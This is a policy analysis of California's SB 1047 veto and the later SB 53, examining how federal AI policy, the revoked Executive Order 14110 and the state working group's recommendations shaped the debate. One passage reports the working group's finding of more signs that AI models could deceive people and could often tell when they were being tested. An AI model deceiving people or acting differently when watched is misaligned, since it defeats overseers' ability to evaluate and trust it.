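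OpenAI also warned that states would compete with the federal government for a small number of experts. This is a more practical concern than repeated legal duties, and it had some merit. SB 1047's nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have needed specialists in AI safety, in those weapons, and in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks. The Attorney General would presumably have needed technical staff too. But OpenAI did not estimate how many people California would have taken from federal work, and a single board would not have taken many.

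Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the case for federal control more carefully, in a letter to the Assembly speaker on 19 August. They pointed out that they had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, including its privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act. They thought SB 1047 was different because "the federal interest is substantial". They argued that the United States was competing with China and that only the federal government could negotiate international rules. They also argued that state law had limited reach, because if California restricted the open release of a modified model, someone in another state could still post it online for Californians to download.

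The two representatives wrote after the Assembly had amended the bill, and said Wiener had made "great improvements". They also supported its whistleblower protections and new public reporting, but still thought Congress should take the lead.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this", but said that it had not and doubted that it would. By OpenAI's reasoning, he said, California would never have passed its data privacy law, leaving Californians without that protection. He also noted that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. He argued that testing models for catastrophic risks could only help national security, and cited endorsements from Shanahan and from Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense.

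Gandhi added that a state law would not prevent Congress from acting, and that if the House members disliked California's rules, they could pass a federal law that preempted them. This reply is weak because it assumes Congress could pass a law, when the case for the bill was that it couldn't. A deadlocked Congress would also have left a badly designed state law in place.

The deadlock was hard to dispute. Fortune (2024) reported in July that attempts to regulate AI at the federal level had "proved elusive" in an election year. The bills that OpenAI cited would not have filled the gap, because, as OpenAI described them, none would have imposed a safety duty on a frontier developer. One would have given congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research computing, and a third would have supported AI education.

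After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to hold the House members to their preference for federal action by urging them to lead on a national law, beginning with the whistleblower protections the members had praised in SB 1047 (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

### One rule or many

OpenAI wanted "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association wrote that the federal government was already working with industry on an approach "intended to provide uniformity across the nation". The U.S. Chamber worried that differing state laws would discourage companies from using open-source models and hurt small businesses most.

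The concern is sensible. A company sells the same AI model everywhere, so conflicting state rules could force it to follow the strictest ones or withhold the model from some states. If the rules differed without conflicting, the company might have to prepare several versions of the same safety report.

But SB 1047 alone would not have created a patchwork of state laws. Wiener described its safeguards as the first in the nation, so the problem would have come later, if other states had passed laws that differed from California's. There was also no national safety rule in 2024 for California to depart from. The Institute's guidance was voluntary, so companies could follow all, some or none of it.

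Wiener's side had no full answer to this claim. Gandhi's point about preemption meant that Congress could restore uniformity later, which is true but little help to a company that has to comply in the meantime. The bill reduced the problem somewhat by tying the state's audit rules to federal guidance. If other states had done the same, their audit rules would at least have had a common source.

### The veto message

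Newsom's veto message to the Senate doesn't contain the words "duplicate", "patchwork" or "preempt", and it doesn't mention Executive Order 14110. The only executive order in it is the one Newsom issued in September 2023 to start the state's work on AI.

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also said it applied strict standards to basic functions without considering how people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Finally, he said the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

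He directly rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he continued, "especially absent federal action by Congress", but it had to be based on evidence and science.

Newsom next wrote that the AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks using "evidence-based approaches". He then cited his own state agencies, which were studying how AI might threaten California's infrastructure. He called these "just a few examples" of expert work that could inform policymakers.

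Newsom mentioned the Institute as an example of the kind of evidence he wanted. He did not say that its work made a state law unnecessary, and he mentioned state research alongside it, which would be odd if he objected to California repeating federal work. His three reasons for the veto would be the same without the sentence about the Institute. Duplication was therefore not one of his reasons. The reference to the Institute supported a different one, the lack of evidence, which is closest to Lofgren's claim that the bill was premature.

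Lofgren may have influenced the wording of Newsom's message. He described the Institute's guidance as meant "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Lofgren had used the same words in her letter of 7 August for the kind of AI governance she supported. This suggests that whoever drafted the message had read her letter, though it could be a coincidence.

Others also saw evidence as the main issue. In his statement on the day of the veto, Wiener attacked the suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis, but did not defend it against a charge of duplication. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized the veto for legislators considering SB 53. Its staff wrote that Newsom had acknowledged the risks but emphasized "the evidence dilemma", the need to make policy before the evidence is available.

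Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his veto message. He had received letters making all four claims, and the letters may have made the veto easier. But he did not use the duplication argument in the message, though he could have done so at no obvious risk, since members of his own party and much of the industry were already making it.

Newsom tied the case for a California law to the absence of "federal action by Congress", and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI when he wrote that. In 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was a presidential order, not an act of Congress, so by Newsom's test the case for state action was about as strong in September 2024 as it was after the revocation.

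### Which claims relied on federal work continuing

The claim that SB 1047 duplicated federal work rested mainly on a forecast. Existing federal duties had little in common with the bill's, so the claim required Washington to add more. The federal duties also had to last, because the bill's audits and largest penalties would not have started until January 2026. Executive Order 14110 was revoked almost a year before that date.

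The claim that SB 1047 was premature depended only partly on a forecast. Lofgren's assessment of the science was about 2024, but the advice to wait for federal guidance assumed that the guidance would arrive. That forecast turned out better than the one about the executive order, since the Institute survived the revocation, although with a new name and different priorities.

A person could believe on principle that Washington should regulate frontier AI, even if the federal government did nothing. But this was a much more persuasive reason to veto a particular bill if federal action was coming. Lofgren evidently thought so, saying in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance".

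The opponents' argument that AI rules should be uniform across the country did not depend on the executive order, which had never set safety rules for developers to follow. Different state laws are a burden whether or not a federal rule exists. Expecting a single national rule meant predicting that Congress would pass one, and nothing Trump did on 20 January 2025 changed the chance of that very much.

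People on both sides of the SB 1047 debate knew in 2024 that the federal work was fragile. In February, eleven months before the revocation, Wiener's office said the future of Biden's order was "in doubt". The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2024), which advised the White House, noted that the AI Safety Institute existed partly to carry out directives in that order. No statute protected the Institute. In July, 50 groups signed a letter asking the Senate commerce committee for such a statute (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), and in October the industry association ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation were still asking Congress for one (ITI and ARI, 2024). OpenAI also supported such a statute, while citing the Institute as a reason for California to hold back.

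The California Chamber of Commerce said the federal government was "taking action" but acknowledged that the election could change that. It urged Newsom not to let "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" push the state into a hasty law, because "election outcomes do not preclude California from acting next year".

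## Did the loss of the federal order shape the working group's report?

The revocation probably had little effect on what the working group recommended. The final report, published on 17 June 2025, refers to the revocation once, when it calls Executive Order 14110 "since-rescinded" in a survey of AI policy around the world. The experts based their recommendations on the problem that AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, which was equally true while the order was in force.

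The claim that the revocation "shaped" the report could mean that the experts would have given different advice if the order had stood. It could also mean that the revocation made the same advice more urgent, or only that it was part of the setting in which they wrote.

### A mandate older than the revocation

Newsom gave the three co-leads their task on the day he vetoed SB 1047, sixteen weeks before Trump took office. He wanted help assessing what generative AI could do and where it was heading, the kind of analysis he had complained the bill lacked. In 2025, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also told legislators that the group originated with the veto.

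The group's timetable also predates the revocation. In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024), dated 11 December, the co-leads promised to review recent research on frontier models' capabilities and risks. They expected to share a first draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final version by summer, and they met both dates. The update doesn't mention federal policy.

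Trump had won the presidential election five weeks before that update, so the co-leads may well have expected him to revoke the order. But nothing in the plan responds to that possibility.

A commentary in Tech Policy Press also traced the group's origin to the veto, but took a less favorable view. It compared Newsom's decision to commission a report with the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used research to delay legislation. It also criticized the final version for appearing more than halfway through the legislative year and hardly addressing AI companies' legal liability.

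### What the experts recommended, and why

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It reasoned that developers understand their own models best, so the state should get them to disclose what they know and enable outsiders to check it. The main recommendations were public disclosure, third-party risk assessment, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system.

Bommasani and colleagues began their case for disclosure with how little developers tell the public. They relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 32 percent for the sources of training data, 47 percent for the models' risks, 31 percent for what developers do about those risks, and 15 percent for the models' effects once in use. Without such information, the group argued, the public can't judge the companies' practices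 and lawmakers can't tell whether they need to do more.

The experts wanted more disclosure in five areas: data, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. They also thought developers should often disclose this to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice a technology's harms first and governments have limited resources. Reports under Executive Order 14110 went to the Commerce Department in confidence, so most of the disclosure gap the group described would have remained even if Trump had kept the order.

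Disclosure can conflict with trade secrets, security, privacy, free speech and innovation. The group answered that the industry was still far from having to sacrifice any of these for openness. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, their competitors know some of it, and the most sensitive parts could go to the government alone. This argument is convincing for general descriptions of how a company manages risk. It is less convincing for details of a particular weakness in a model, and the experts accepted that developers should reveal those details carefully, after warning the companies that could fix the weakness.

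They also drew on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues thought independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence sooner. They said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives, but some commenters on the draft still found the comparison unfair because AI companies voluntarily publish safety frameworks and reports on their models.

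Disclosure can only reveal what a developer knows, and the group thought developers couldn't fully understand such a new technology alone, so its second recommendation was outside evaluation. Outside evaluators are far more numerous than a company's own testers, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial stake in the result. But companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of research, and evaluators risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", legal protection for people who test models in good faith. The working group cited the letter and supported the idea.

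Even evaluators whom a company invites have trouble getting enough access. Hayden Field's article in The Verge, *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* (2025), gives the example of METR, which tests models for OpenAI. METR complained that it had less time with OpenAI's o3 than with earlier models, and too little access to data and to the model's internal reasoning to assess its abilities reliably. OpenAI later said it was looking at ways to share more.

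Whistleblowers can reveal what a company neither discloses nor lets outsiders find. Many existing laws protect employees only when they report a breach of the law, and a company that violates its own safety policy by releasing a model may not have broken any law. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of good-faith reports. They left open whether to protect contractors too, which would improve accountability but cost more. They used a federal statute, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, as their template.

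The last recommendation was adverse event reporting, a term from medicine for collecting reports of harm after a product is in use. It can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. The experts advised starting with a short list of harms so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and the reports would go to agencies with expertise in the relevant field. The group also raised the possibility of exempting developers that test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary of the results.

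The working group acknowledged two practical problems. Some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests that people underreport even when the law requires them to report. Processing the reports can also be expensive. Handling mandatory cyberattack reports at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although the group thought the benefits were likely to be much greater.

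None of these arguments depends on the revocation. The transparency scores are from 2024, when the order was in force. The case for incident reporting builds on a 2023 recommendation by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Some of the working group's members helped write that recommendation, so they held this view more than a year before Trump revoked the order.

SB 1047 is even stronger evidence. The Legislature passed it while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and the bill already contained versions of all four measures: published safety protocols, outside audits, whistleblower protections and incident reports. It is hard to see how the loss of the order could have led the experts to these measures.

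### References to the federal government

The final report mentions federal policy in quite a few places. The table lists the passages most directly about the revocation or the relationship between state and federal rules. The last column uses the working group's summary of its changes after the March draft.

| Subject | What the final report says about federal policy | Listed as a change since March? |
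|---|---|---|
| AI policy worldwide | The Biden administration dealt with foundation models in the "since-rescinded" order | The summary doesn't mention this wording |
| California's role | State policy should leave room for federal action that protects consumers comparably well | Probably; the group expanded its discussion of state and federal policy |
| Tobacco | Weaker federal regulation preempted stronger efforts by the states | Probably; the group added state and federal relations to several historical cases |
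| Disclosure | New state rules should fit with existing rules elsewhere, to limit duplicate work for companies | Yes |
| Third-party assessment | States could use the technical resources and expertise of federal AI institutions | Yes |
| Incident reporting | A federal advisory committee recommended it in 2023, and federal agencies run similar systems for aviation, vaccines and cyberattacks | No |
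| Thresholds | The 2023 order used 10^26 operations, and the AI Safety Institute's tests may help show which risk evaluations to trust | No |

The phrase "since-rescinded" appears in a sentence that also covers the European Union's AI Act. The next sentence lists the G7, the United Nations and several countries that were working on AI policy, and the discussion then moves to the American states. The experts don't describe what the order required or suggest that California should replace it.

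The revocation would have fit more naturally in the part of the introduction on what had changed since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, because Trump revoked the order within that period. But the changes that Bommasani and colleagues describe there are all in the technology and the evidence about its risks. Models had improved by doing more computing while answering a question, and some could carry out tasks on a computer with little help. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Researchers had also found more signs that models could deceive people, and that models could often tell when someone was testing them. In a California State Senate press release for SB 53, Wiener's office quoted from this part of the report on the growing evidence of risk.

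Two small slips suggest that the writers gave little thought to the federal retreat. The chapter on thresholds gives the order's figure as an example of current practice "as of January 2025" without mentioning that the order had been revoked. It also refers to the AI Safety Institute by its old name, two weeks after Lutnick announced the new one. These could be ordinary oversights in a long document, but writers who saw the federal retreat as a main reason for state action would probably have caught them.

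The suggestion that states could use federal expertise counts against the federal-gap argument. It assumes that federal institutions could still test models and would be willing to help a state do so. The experts treated the remaining federal work as useful to California.

The working group raised a milder version of the duplication objection that opponents had made to SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues wanted California to take account of rules elsewhere so that companies would not have to do the same work twice. They listed existing policies, including a California law on training data, the EU's AI Act, and the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from AI companies, and concluded that these left important gaps in transparency. They answered the duplication objection by comparing what each policy covered, so they didn't need to say that the federal government had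 withdrawn.

The passages on tobacco and on room for federal action deal with a different problem, which is that a weak federal law can stop states from passing better ones. In 1966, the federal government began to require one mild sentence of warning on cigarette packs. Companies had lobbied for this warning and fought stronger ones, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Executive Order 14110 never stopped California from doing anything, so its revocation neither created nor removed the danger of a weak federal law blocking stronger state laws.

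The experts' support for federal action was also conditional, as they wanted to keep a path open for federal rules that offered "a comparable degree of protection to consumers". By that standard, California should be willing to give way to a strong federal law but has no reason to welcome a weak one.

### From the March draft to the final report

Federal developments after March can't explain why the group made its four main recommendations, because all four were already in the draft of 18 March. The nonprofit news organization CalMatters reported that the draft favored disclosure of risks, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and possibly a system for telling the government about dangerous capabilities. *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*, published by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, described much the same recommendations. It called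 whistleblower protection critically important and listed adverse event reporting among the draft's highlights.

The draft appeared eight weeks after the revocation, but the public response hardly mentioned the lost order. CalMatters reported the reactions of five people outside the group, and none of them brought it up. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the experts for reviewing existing laws and powers so that new rules would not duplicate them. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy thought the draft mostly told California to wait. He warned that if the state did nothing, it would lose the lead to other states, which would then set the terms.

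Specialists' written comments also focused on other subjects. *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), submitted on 8 April, mainly covered legal liability and insurance, the design of whistleblower protections, and how to keep thresholds up to date. Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency and evidence.

The working group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and nonprofit groups. According to its summary of the revisions, the group added or expanded much of its discussion of federal policy after March. It wrote more about how state policy relates to policy elsewhere, "especially the federal government", and added the suggestion about using existing technical expertise.

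The timing suggests that the revocation did not prompt these additions. The group finished its March draft in the weeks after Trump signed the revoking order, but did not strengthen this part of the report until later that spring.

Bommasani and colleagues give a clue to the reason in their summary of the feedback, which notes that several comments warning against overregulation had arrived "prior to recent developments at the federal level". The group had asked for comments between 18 March and 8 April, after the January revocation, so the revocation cannot be one of those developments. They were most likely referring to the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was considering when the final report came out.

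On the day of publication, Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers, similarly told Field that the conversation about AI policy had "completely shifted on the federal level" since the draft. That again places the important change after March. Singer thought California could lead a "harmonization effort" among the states around sensible policies with broad support. This was a reply to supporters of the moratorium, who were complaining about a patchwork of state laws.

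### How Newsom presented the two versions

Newsom's office emphasized federal politics much more than the experts did, but only in June. The Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), the press release for the March draft, doesn't mention Trump, Executive Order 14110 or any lack of federal rules. It says California has a special responsibility because it is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. The release would have been an obvious place to mention the revocation if the governor's office had seen it as a reason for the experts' work.

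Three months later the tone was completely different. The press release for the final version, the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), opens with an attack on the president's spending bill, which included the moratorium. Newsom accuses Trump of "dismantling laws protecting public safety", by which he meant state laws. The release's examples are California's bans on AI-generated child pornography, deepfake pornography and robocall scams aimed at the elderly, which have little to do with the safety of frontier models.

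The June release doesn't mention Executive Order 14110 either. It criticizes Washington for wanting to stop California from protecting people, not for ending its own protections. A reader who knew the working group's report only from this release could easily conclude that the experts had written it in response to Trump. But the report's main recommendations had been public since March, when the same office presented them without mentioning the president.

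### Cause, urgency or setting

The evidence is strongest against the idea that the revocation caused the recommendations. Newsom had asked for the report before the revocation, the Legislature had already passed similar measures, and the experts' reasons would have applied equally under Biden's order.

The idea that the revocation made the advice more urgent is harder to dismiss, because the group clearly wanted California to act soon. Bommasani and colleagues warned that the opportunity to set good rules for AI might not last. One of their examples was the early internet, which was designed for a small community whose members trusted one another. Security was much harder to add later, and in 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Another example was the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, but the federal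 government didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968. The group thought society had much less time to settle the rules for AI.

These are arguments about how fast technology changes and how quickly early choices become permanent. The group did not argue that California should hurry because the federal government had pulled back. It came closest in a passage on the courts, where it noted that judges apply general laws to a new technology when no specific law exists. It preferred clear legislation, "including at the state level". But Congress had passed no such legislation before January 2025 either, so the same argument applied throughout Biden's term.

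The report barely mentions the revocation, but the working group's members may still have cared about it. They were academics and policy researchers writing for a Democratic governor, and they had said they would not take sides on any bill. A passage blaming Trump would have made the report look partisan and might have lost it some of the industry support it received. Some members may have privately felt that the state's role had become more important, but the public record doesn't show it, and Singer's remark to Field is about what happened after March.

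The revocation was therefore mainly background, but it may have had one practical effect, since it left the experts with no federal reporting system to take into account. If Biden's order had survived and the Commerce Department had started collecting quarterly reports, the advice to avoid duplicate work would have applied to that system. The experts would presumably have told California to align its own testing and security requirements with the federal questions, and perhaps to accept copies of the same answers.

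## How did supporters of SB 53 use the federal retreat in the Legislature?

Supporters cited the federal retreat early in 2025 and then mostly stopped. In April, Wiener told a Senate committee that the Trump administration was destroying protections against AI risks. By July he was relying on the working group's report instead. Before the final votes in September, the main argument about federal policy in legislators' papers was one sentence from Anthropic about the lack of agreement in Washington. In five of the main committee and floor analyses, written between April and September, Wiener, the staff and the letter writers never mention Executive Order 14110 as a reason for the bill.

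### Umberg's commentary in January

Thomas Umberg, a Democratic state senator from Orange County, made the most direct argument that the revocation called for state action. He wrote in *With AI Executive Order Rescinded, California Must Lead on AI Regulation*, first published in the Sacramento Bee in January 2025, that Trump had rescinded an order meant to reduce AI's risks to consumers, workers and national security. He expected little from Washington with "a divided Congress", so he argued that California had to "step up". Republicans controlled both houses by then, so he presumably meant that the parties could not agree on a law.

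Umberg's view mattered because he chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, which heard SB 53 in April. But he didn't mention SB 53, which was still only one sentence long. He wanted California to combat misinformation, adopt uniform definitions and follow the European Union's AI Act. He also wanted the state to stop basing its rules on technical measures such as floating-point operations and to target particular harmful uses instead. Umberg still voted for SB 53, which ended up with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

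He also did not mention the order's reporting requirements, the part that dealt most directly with frontier models. He treated the revocation as a reason for California to regulate AI in general, so a legislator could accept his whole argument and still prefer a law on deepfakes to one on frontier developers.

### "Shredding the guardrails"

Wiener made his own version of the argument in a statement for the 8 April hearing. He said California's leadership on AI is "more critical than ever" because the new administration is "shredding the guardrails" meant to keep Americans safe from advanced AI (California Senate Judiciary Committee staff, 2025). He didn't say which guardrails he meant, but the most likely one is Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked eleven weeks earlier.

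Wiener used the federal retreat to argue that California's leadership was urgent, but the bill attached to this statement would not have taken over any of the duties lost with the order. The 27 March version would have protected whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on the computing for a model, and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. It would not have required any company to report its training runs, security measures or test results to anyone.

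The committee's staff argued more broadly that AI still had no comprehensive regulatory framework, although legislators across the country had introduced many bills. They added that most government bodies lacked the expertise to assess these models without help from insiders. Given the "regulatory vacuum in this industry", which they didn't blame on Trump, they argued that employees who raised concerns could help stop companies from releasing unsafe systems.

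Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it or help write it. In a joint letter with other supporters, the three groups explained why the lack of regulation was a particular problem for whistleblowers. As the working group also noted, existing law mainly protects employees who report illegal acts, and in "a nearly unregulated industry" dangerous behavior might be legal.

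This was the most precise argument about a gap, because the sponsors identified a specific result of the missing rules and a provision to fix it. But it would have been almost as strong under Biden's order, which did not make it illegal to release a dangerous model. An employee might have had protection for reporting a company that ignored the Commerce Department's mandatory survey, because the company could have been breaking the law.

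The April bill also protected employees who took their concerns to federal authorities. Its supporters evidently hadn't given up on Washington altogether.

### The threatened ban on state laws

In May, a ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in the U.S. House budget bill gave California legislators a second complaint about federal AI policy. According to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), more than 30 state legislators from both parties wrote to House leaders on 20 May to warn that the ban threatened public safety and state sovereignty.

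The U.S. Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, as the Transparency Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* (2025) recorded. But by the time SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's decision in September, a moratorium was "back in play in Congress", according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025).

Objecting to the ban was different from regretting the loss of the order. Trump's revocation left California as free to legislate as before, whereas the ban would have prevented it from enforcing its AI laws. A Republican who thought Biden's order was a mistake could still sign the May letter to defend the state's powers. The ban also threatened many kinds of state AI law, most of them unrelated to frontier models.

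### A bigger bill and a different argument in July

On 9 July, Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency and incident-reporting bill. It now partly overlapped with Executive Order 14110, because it would require large developers to describe their testing and security. The announcement was the time for Wiener to present the bill as a replacement for the order, if he saw it that way.

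Wiener dropped the federal government from his statement in the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). He traces the bill to Newsom's veto and the working group, and quotes the group on the growing evidence of severe risks and on California's "unique opportunity" to address them. He likewise appealed to experts in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, saying lawmakers should work with "our top AI minds". His co-sponsor Encode AI (2025) also presented the amendments as a way to write the experts' recommendations into law.

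In their July letter, the sponsors still said SB 53 would address "this much needed gap". They called advanced AI "mostly unregulated" and said companies were managing its risks without any duty to inform the public or report serious incidents. The letter doesn't mention the federal government, although its wording resembles the federal-gap argument. The gap it describes is in public disclosure, which Biden's order had not provided either.

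Another natural place for the argument would have been the bill's findings, the formal reasons that legislators put at the start of a bill. The July draft had fourteen, on subjects such as California's universities, the benefits of AI, the risk of catastrophe and how much more companies know than the public. None is about federal law or the lack of it. According to one finding, developers had "already voluntarily committed" to safety protocols and to publishing risk assessments. The drafters thus compared the bill with companies' own promises, some of which the Biden White House had obtained.

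Committee staff didn't compare SB 53 with the federal order either. They compared it at length with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill awaiting its governor's decision, and more briefly with the European Union's AI Act. They also reprinted Newsom's 2024 remark that a California-only approach might be warranted "absent federal action by Congress". They didn't comment on the quotation, though Congress still hadn't acted.

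None of these documents explains why Wiener changed his argument. Most likely he had found a better one, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking evidence and his own experts had since published a report containing plenty of evidence. Wiener may also have wanted to avoid annoying Republicans, but this seems less likely because the Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee had voted for the bill in April, when their committee papers included his attack on the administration.

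### What legislators read in September

Wiener's statement in the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) is even shorter. He lists what the bill would do and says that safety does not stifle success. Anthropic, which had decided to support the bill, made the argument about the federal government. It wrote that frontier AI safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level", but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

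Anthropic conceded two of the opponents' main points against SB 1047, that Washington was the better place to regulate frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable. Unlike them, it didn't think there was time to wait. This reasoning doesn't depend on the revocation, because there had been no consensus in Washington under Biden either.

The sentence was also a small part of Anthropic's letter, which gave much more space to the company's other reasons. Anthropic liked that SB 53 required disclosure without dictating technical methods, and said that large developers, including itself, already did most of what the bill required. It also worried that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with competitors.

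The Assembly and Senate had different analyses for their final votes. Anthropic's letter is the only argument in support in the Assembly's floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025), so members could easily have found its remark about Washington. The Senate's analysis (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) contains no argument about the federal retreat. Its staff reused Wiener's July statement and the sponsors' July letter, and some of this material was out of date. It describes companies sending incident reports to the Attorney General, although the latest amendments had given that job to the Office of Emergency Services. Members may have said more about the federal retreat in speeches, which the analyses don't record.

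In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Wiener said he still had no faith in the federal government to pass meaningful AI safety rules, so states needed to act. He also thought the tech industry had captured the Trump administration.

But Senator Scott Wiener didn't use the federal retreat to promote the bill after it passed. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, a release from his office, again relied on the working group and on the value of making companies' voluntary commitments binding. The closest it came to arguing that the bill would fill a federal gap was a comment from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, who said AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. His complaint applied to every level of government, since state and local officials do much of the inspecting of sandwich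 shops.

### The signing message

Newsom returned to the federal argument on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he told the Senate that California could provide a blueprint for others, especially in the "absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework" and of national safety standards. In the press release, he blamed "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy". He had also criticized federal inaction in a recent conversation with Bill Clinton, according to AP News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025).

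Newsom was probably thinking mainly of Congress, since Congress enacts laws. One could stretch the phrase "policy framework" to include Biden's order, but he didn't mention the order. He had also made much the same argument when he vetoed SB 1047, while the order was still in force. Since he used the argument both when vetoing that bill and when signing SB 53, it can't explain why he treated them differently.

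In his signing message, Newsom raised the problem of duplication, which he had not done in his veto, and treated it as something to fix if it arose. If the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, he wrote, California would need to align its rules with them so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". He noted that the bill already allowed for this in incident reporting, and he asked the Legislature to watch for federal standards. He also hoped the law would press the federal government to act.

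The sponsors' side was more hostile to Washington that day. In *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), the Economic Security Project, an affiliate of one of the bill's sponsors, accused the federal government of giving tech leaders "more authority and less oversight", citing the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation.

### Which federal gap each supporter meant

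Only Umberg named the revoked order, and he did so before SB 53 had any real content.

| Who | When and where | What they said was missing or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Umberg | January 2025, newspaper commentary | The revoked order, and any prospect of action by Congress |
| Wiener | April, statement for Senate Judiciary | Federal "guardrails", probably including the revoked order |
| Senate Judiciary staff | April, committee analysis | Comprehensive regulation of AI by anyone |
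| The bill's sponsors | April and July, letters to committees | Legal duties on AI companies, without mentioning Washington |
| More than 30 California legislators | 20 May, letter to House leaders | The state's power to enforce its AI laws, under the proposed ban |
| Anthropic | September, letter of support | Agreement in Washington on a federal law |
| Wiener | September, press interview | Any prospect of meaningful federal AI safety rules |
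| Newsom | 29 September, signing message and press release | A comprehensive federal policy and national standards |
| Economic Security Project | 29 September, press release | Federal oversight, with the proposed ban as the example |

Supporters of SB 53 referred to the revocation most directly in their two earliest statements. They mentioned the revoked order less often as the bill came to resemble it more closely.

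### What opponents argued instead

In the Legislature, opponents largely stopped arguing that state regulation would duplicate federal work. In September 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce had told Newsom that the federal government was "taking action". In July 2025, it led trade associations in opposing SB 53 unless Wiener amended it, but their letter did not include a request that California wait for the federal government. The closest they came was to suggest that the bill could anticipate "national or international benchmarks" for measuring what models can do, rather than leave the Attorney General to decide which developers it covered.

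The trade associations mostly argued that Wiener's bill should follow the working group's report. They objected that the bill covered only large developers, although the experts had warned that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, could also build risky models. They also thought the bill required developers to publish too much detail about their security, and here too they could quote the experts. They wrote that publishing this detail would be almost like a bank putting a plan of its security cameras online.

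By September, Wiener had addressed some of these objections, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked him for the improvements. The groups still disliked the revenue threshold and the quarterly risk summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. They also complained that a company could face a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

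The three groups did make one argument about duplication in their September letter. They said that California's labor code and federal laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 statute on corporate fraud, already protected whistleblowers at AI companies. The overlap was with general employment law, which the revocation hadn't affected. The groups acknowledged that California's existing protections are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal". The sponsors had said much the same in April, but they saw it as a weakness of the law, while the trade groups valued it because it told companies and employees clearly which actions counted.

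The Chamber of Progress, another tech industry group, opposed the bill outright. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that the paperwork would burden startups, and that the uncertainty could drive AI development out of California. It also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the July version of the bill didn't use. It made no argument about the federal government's role.

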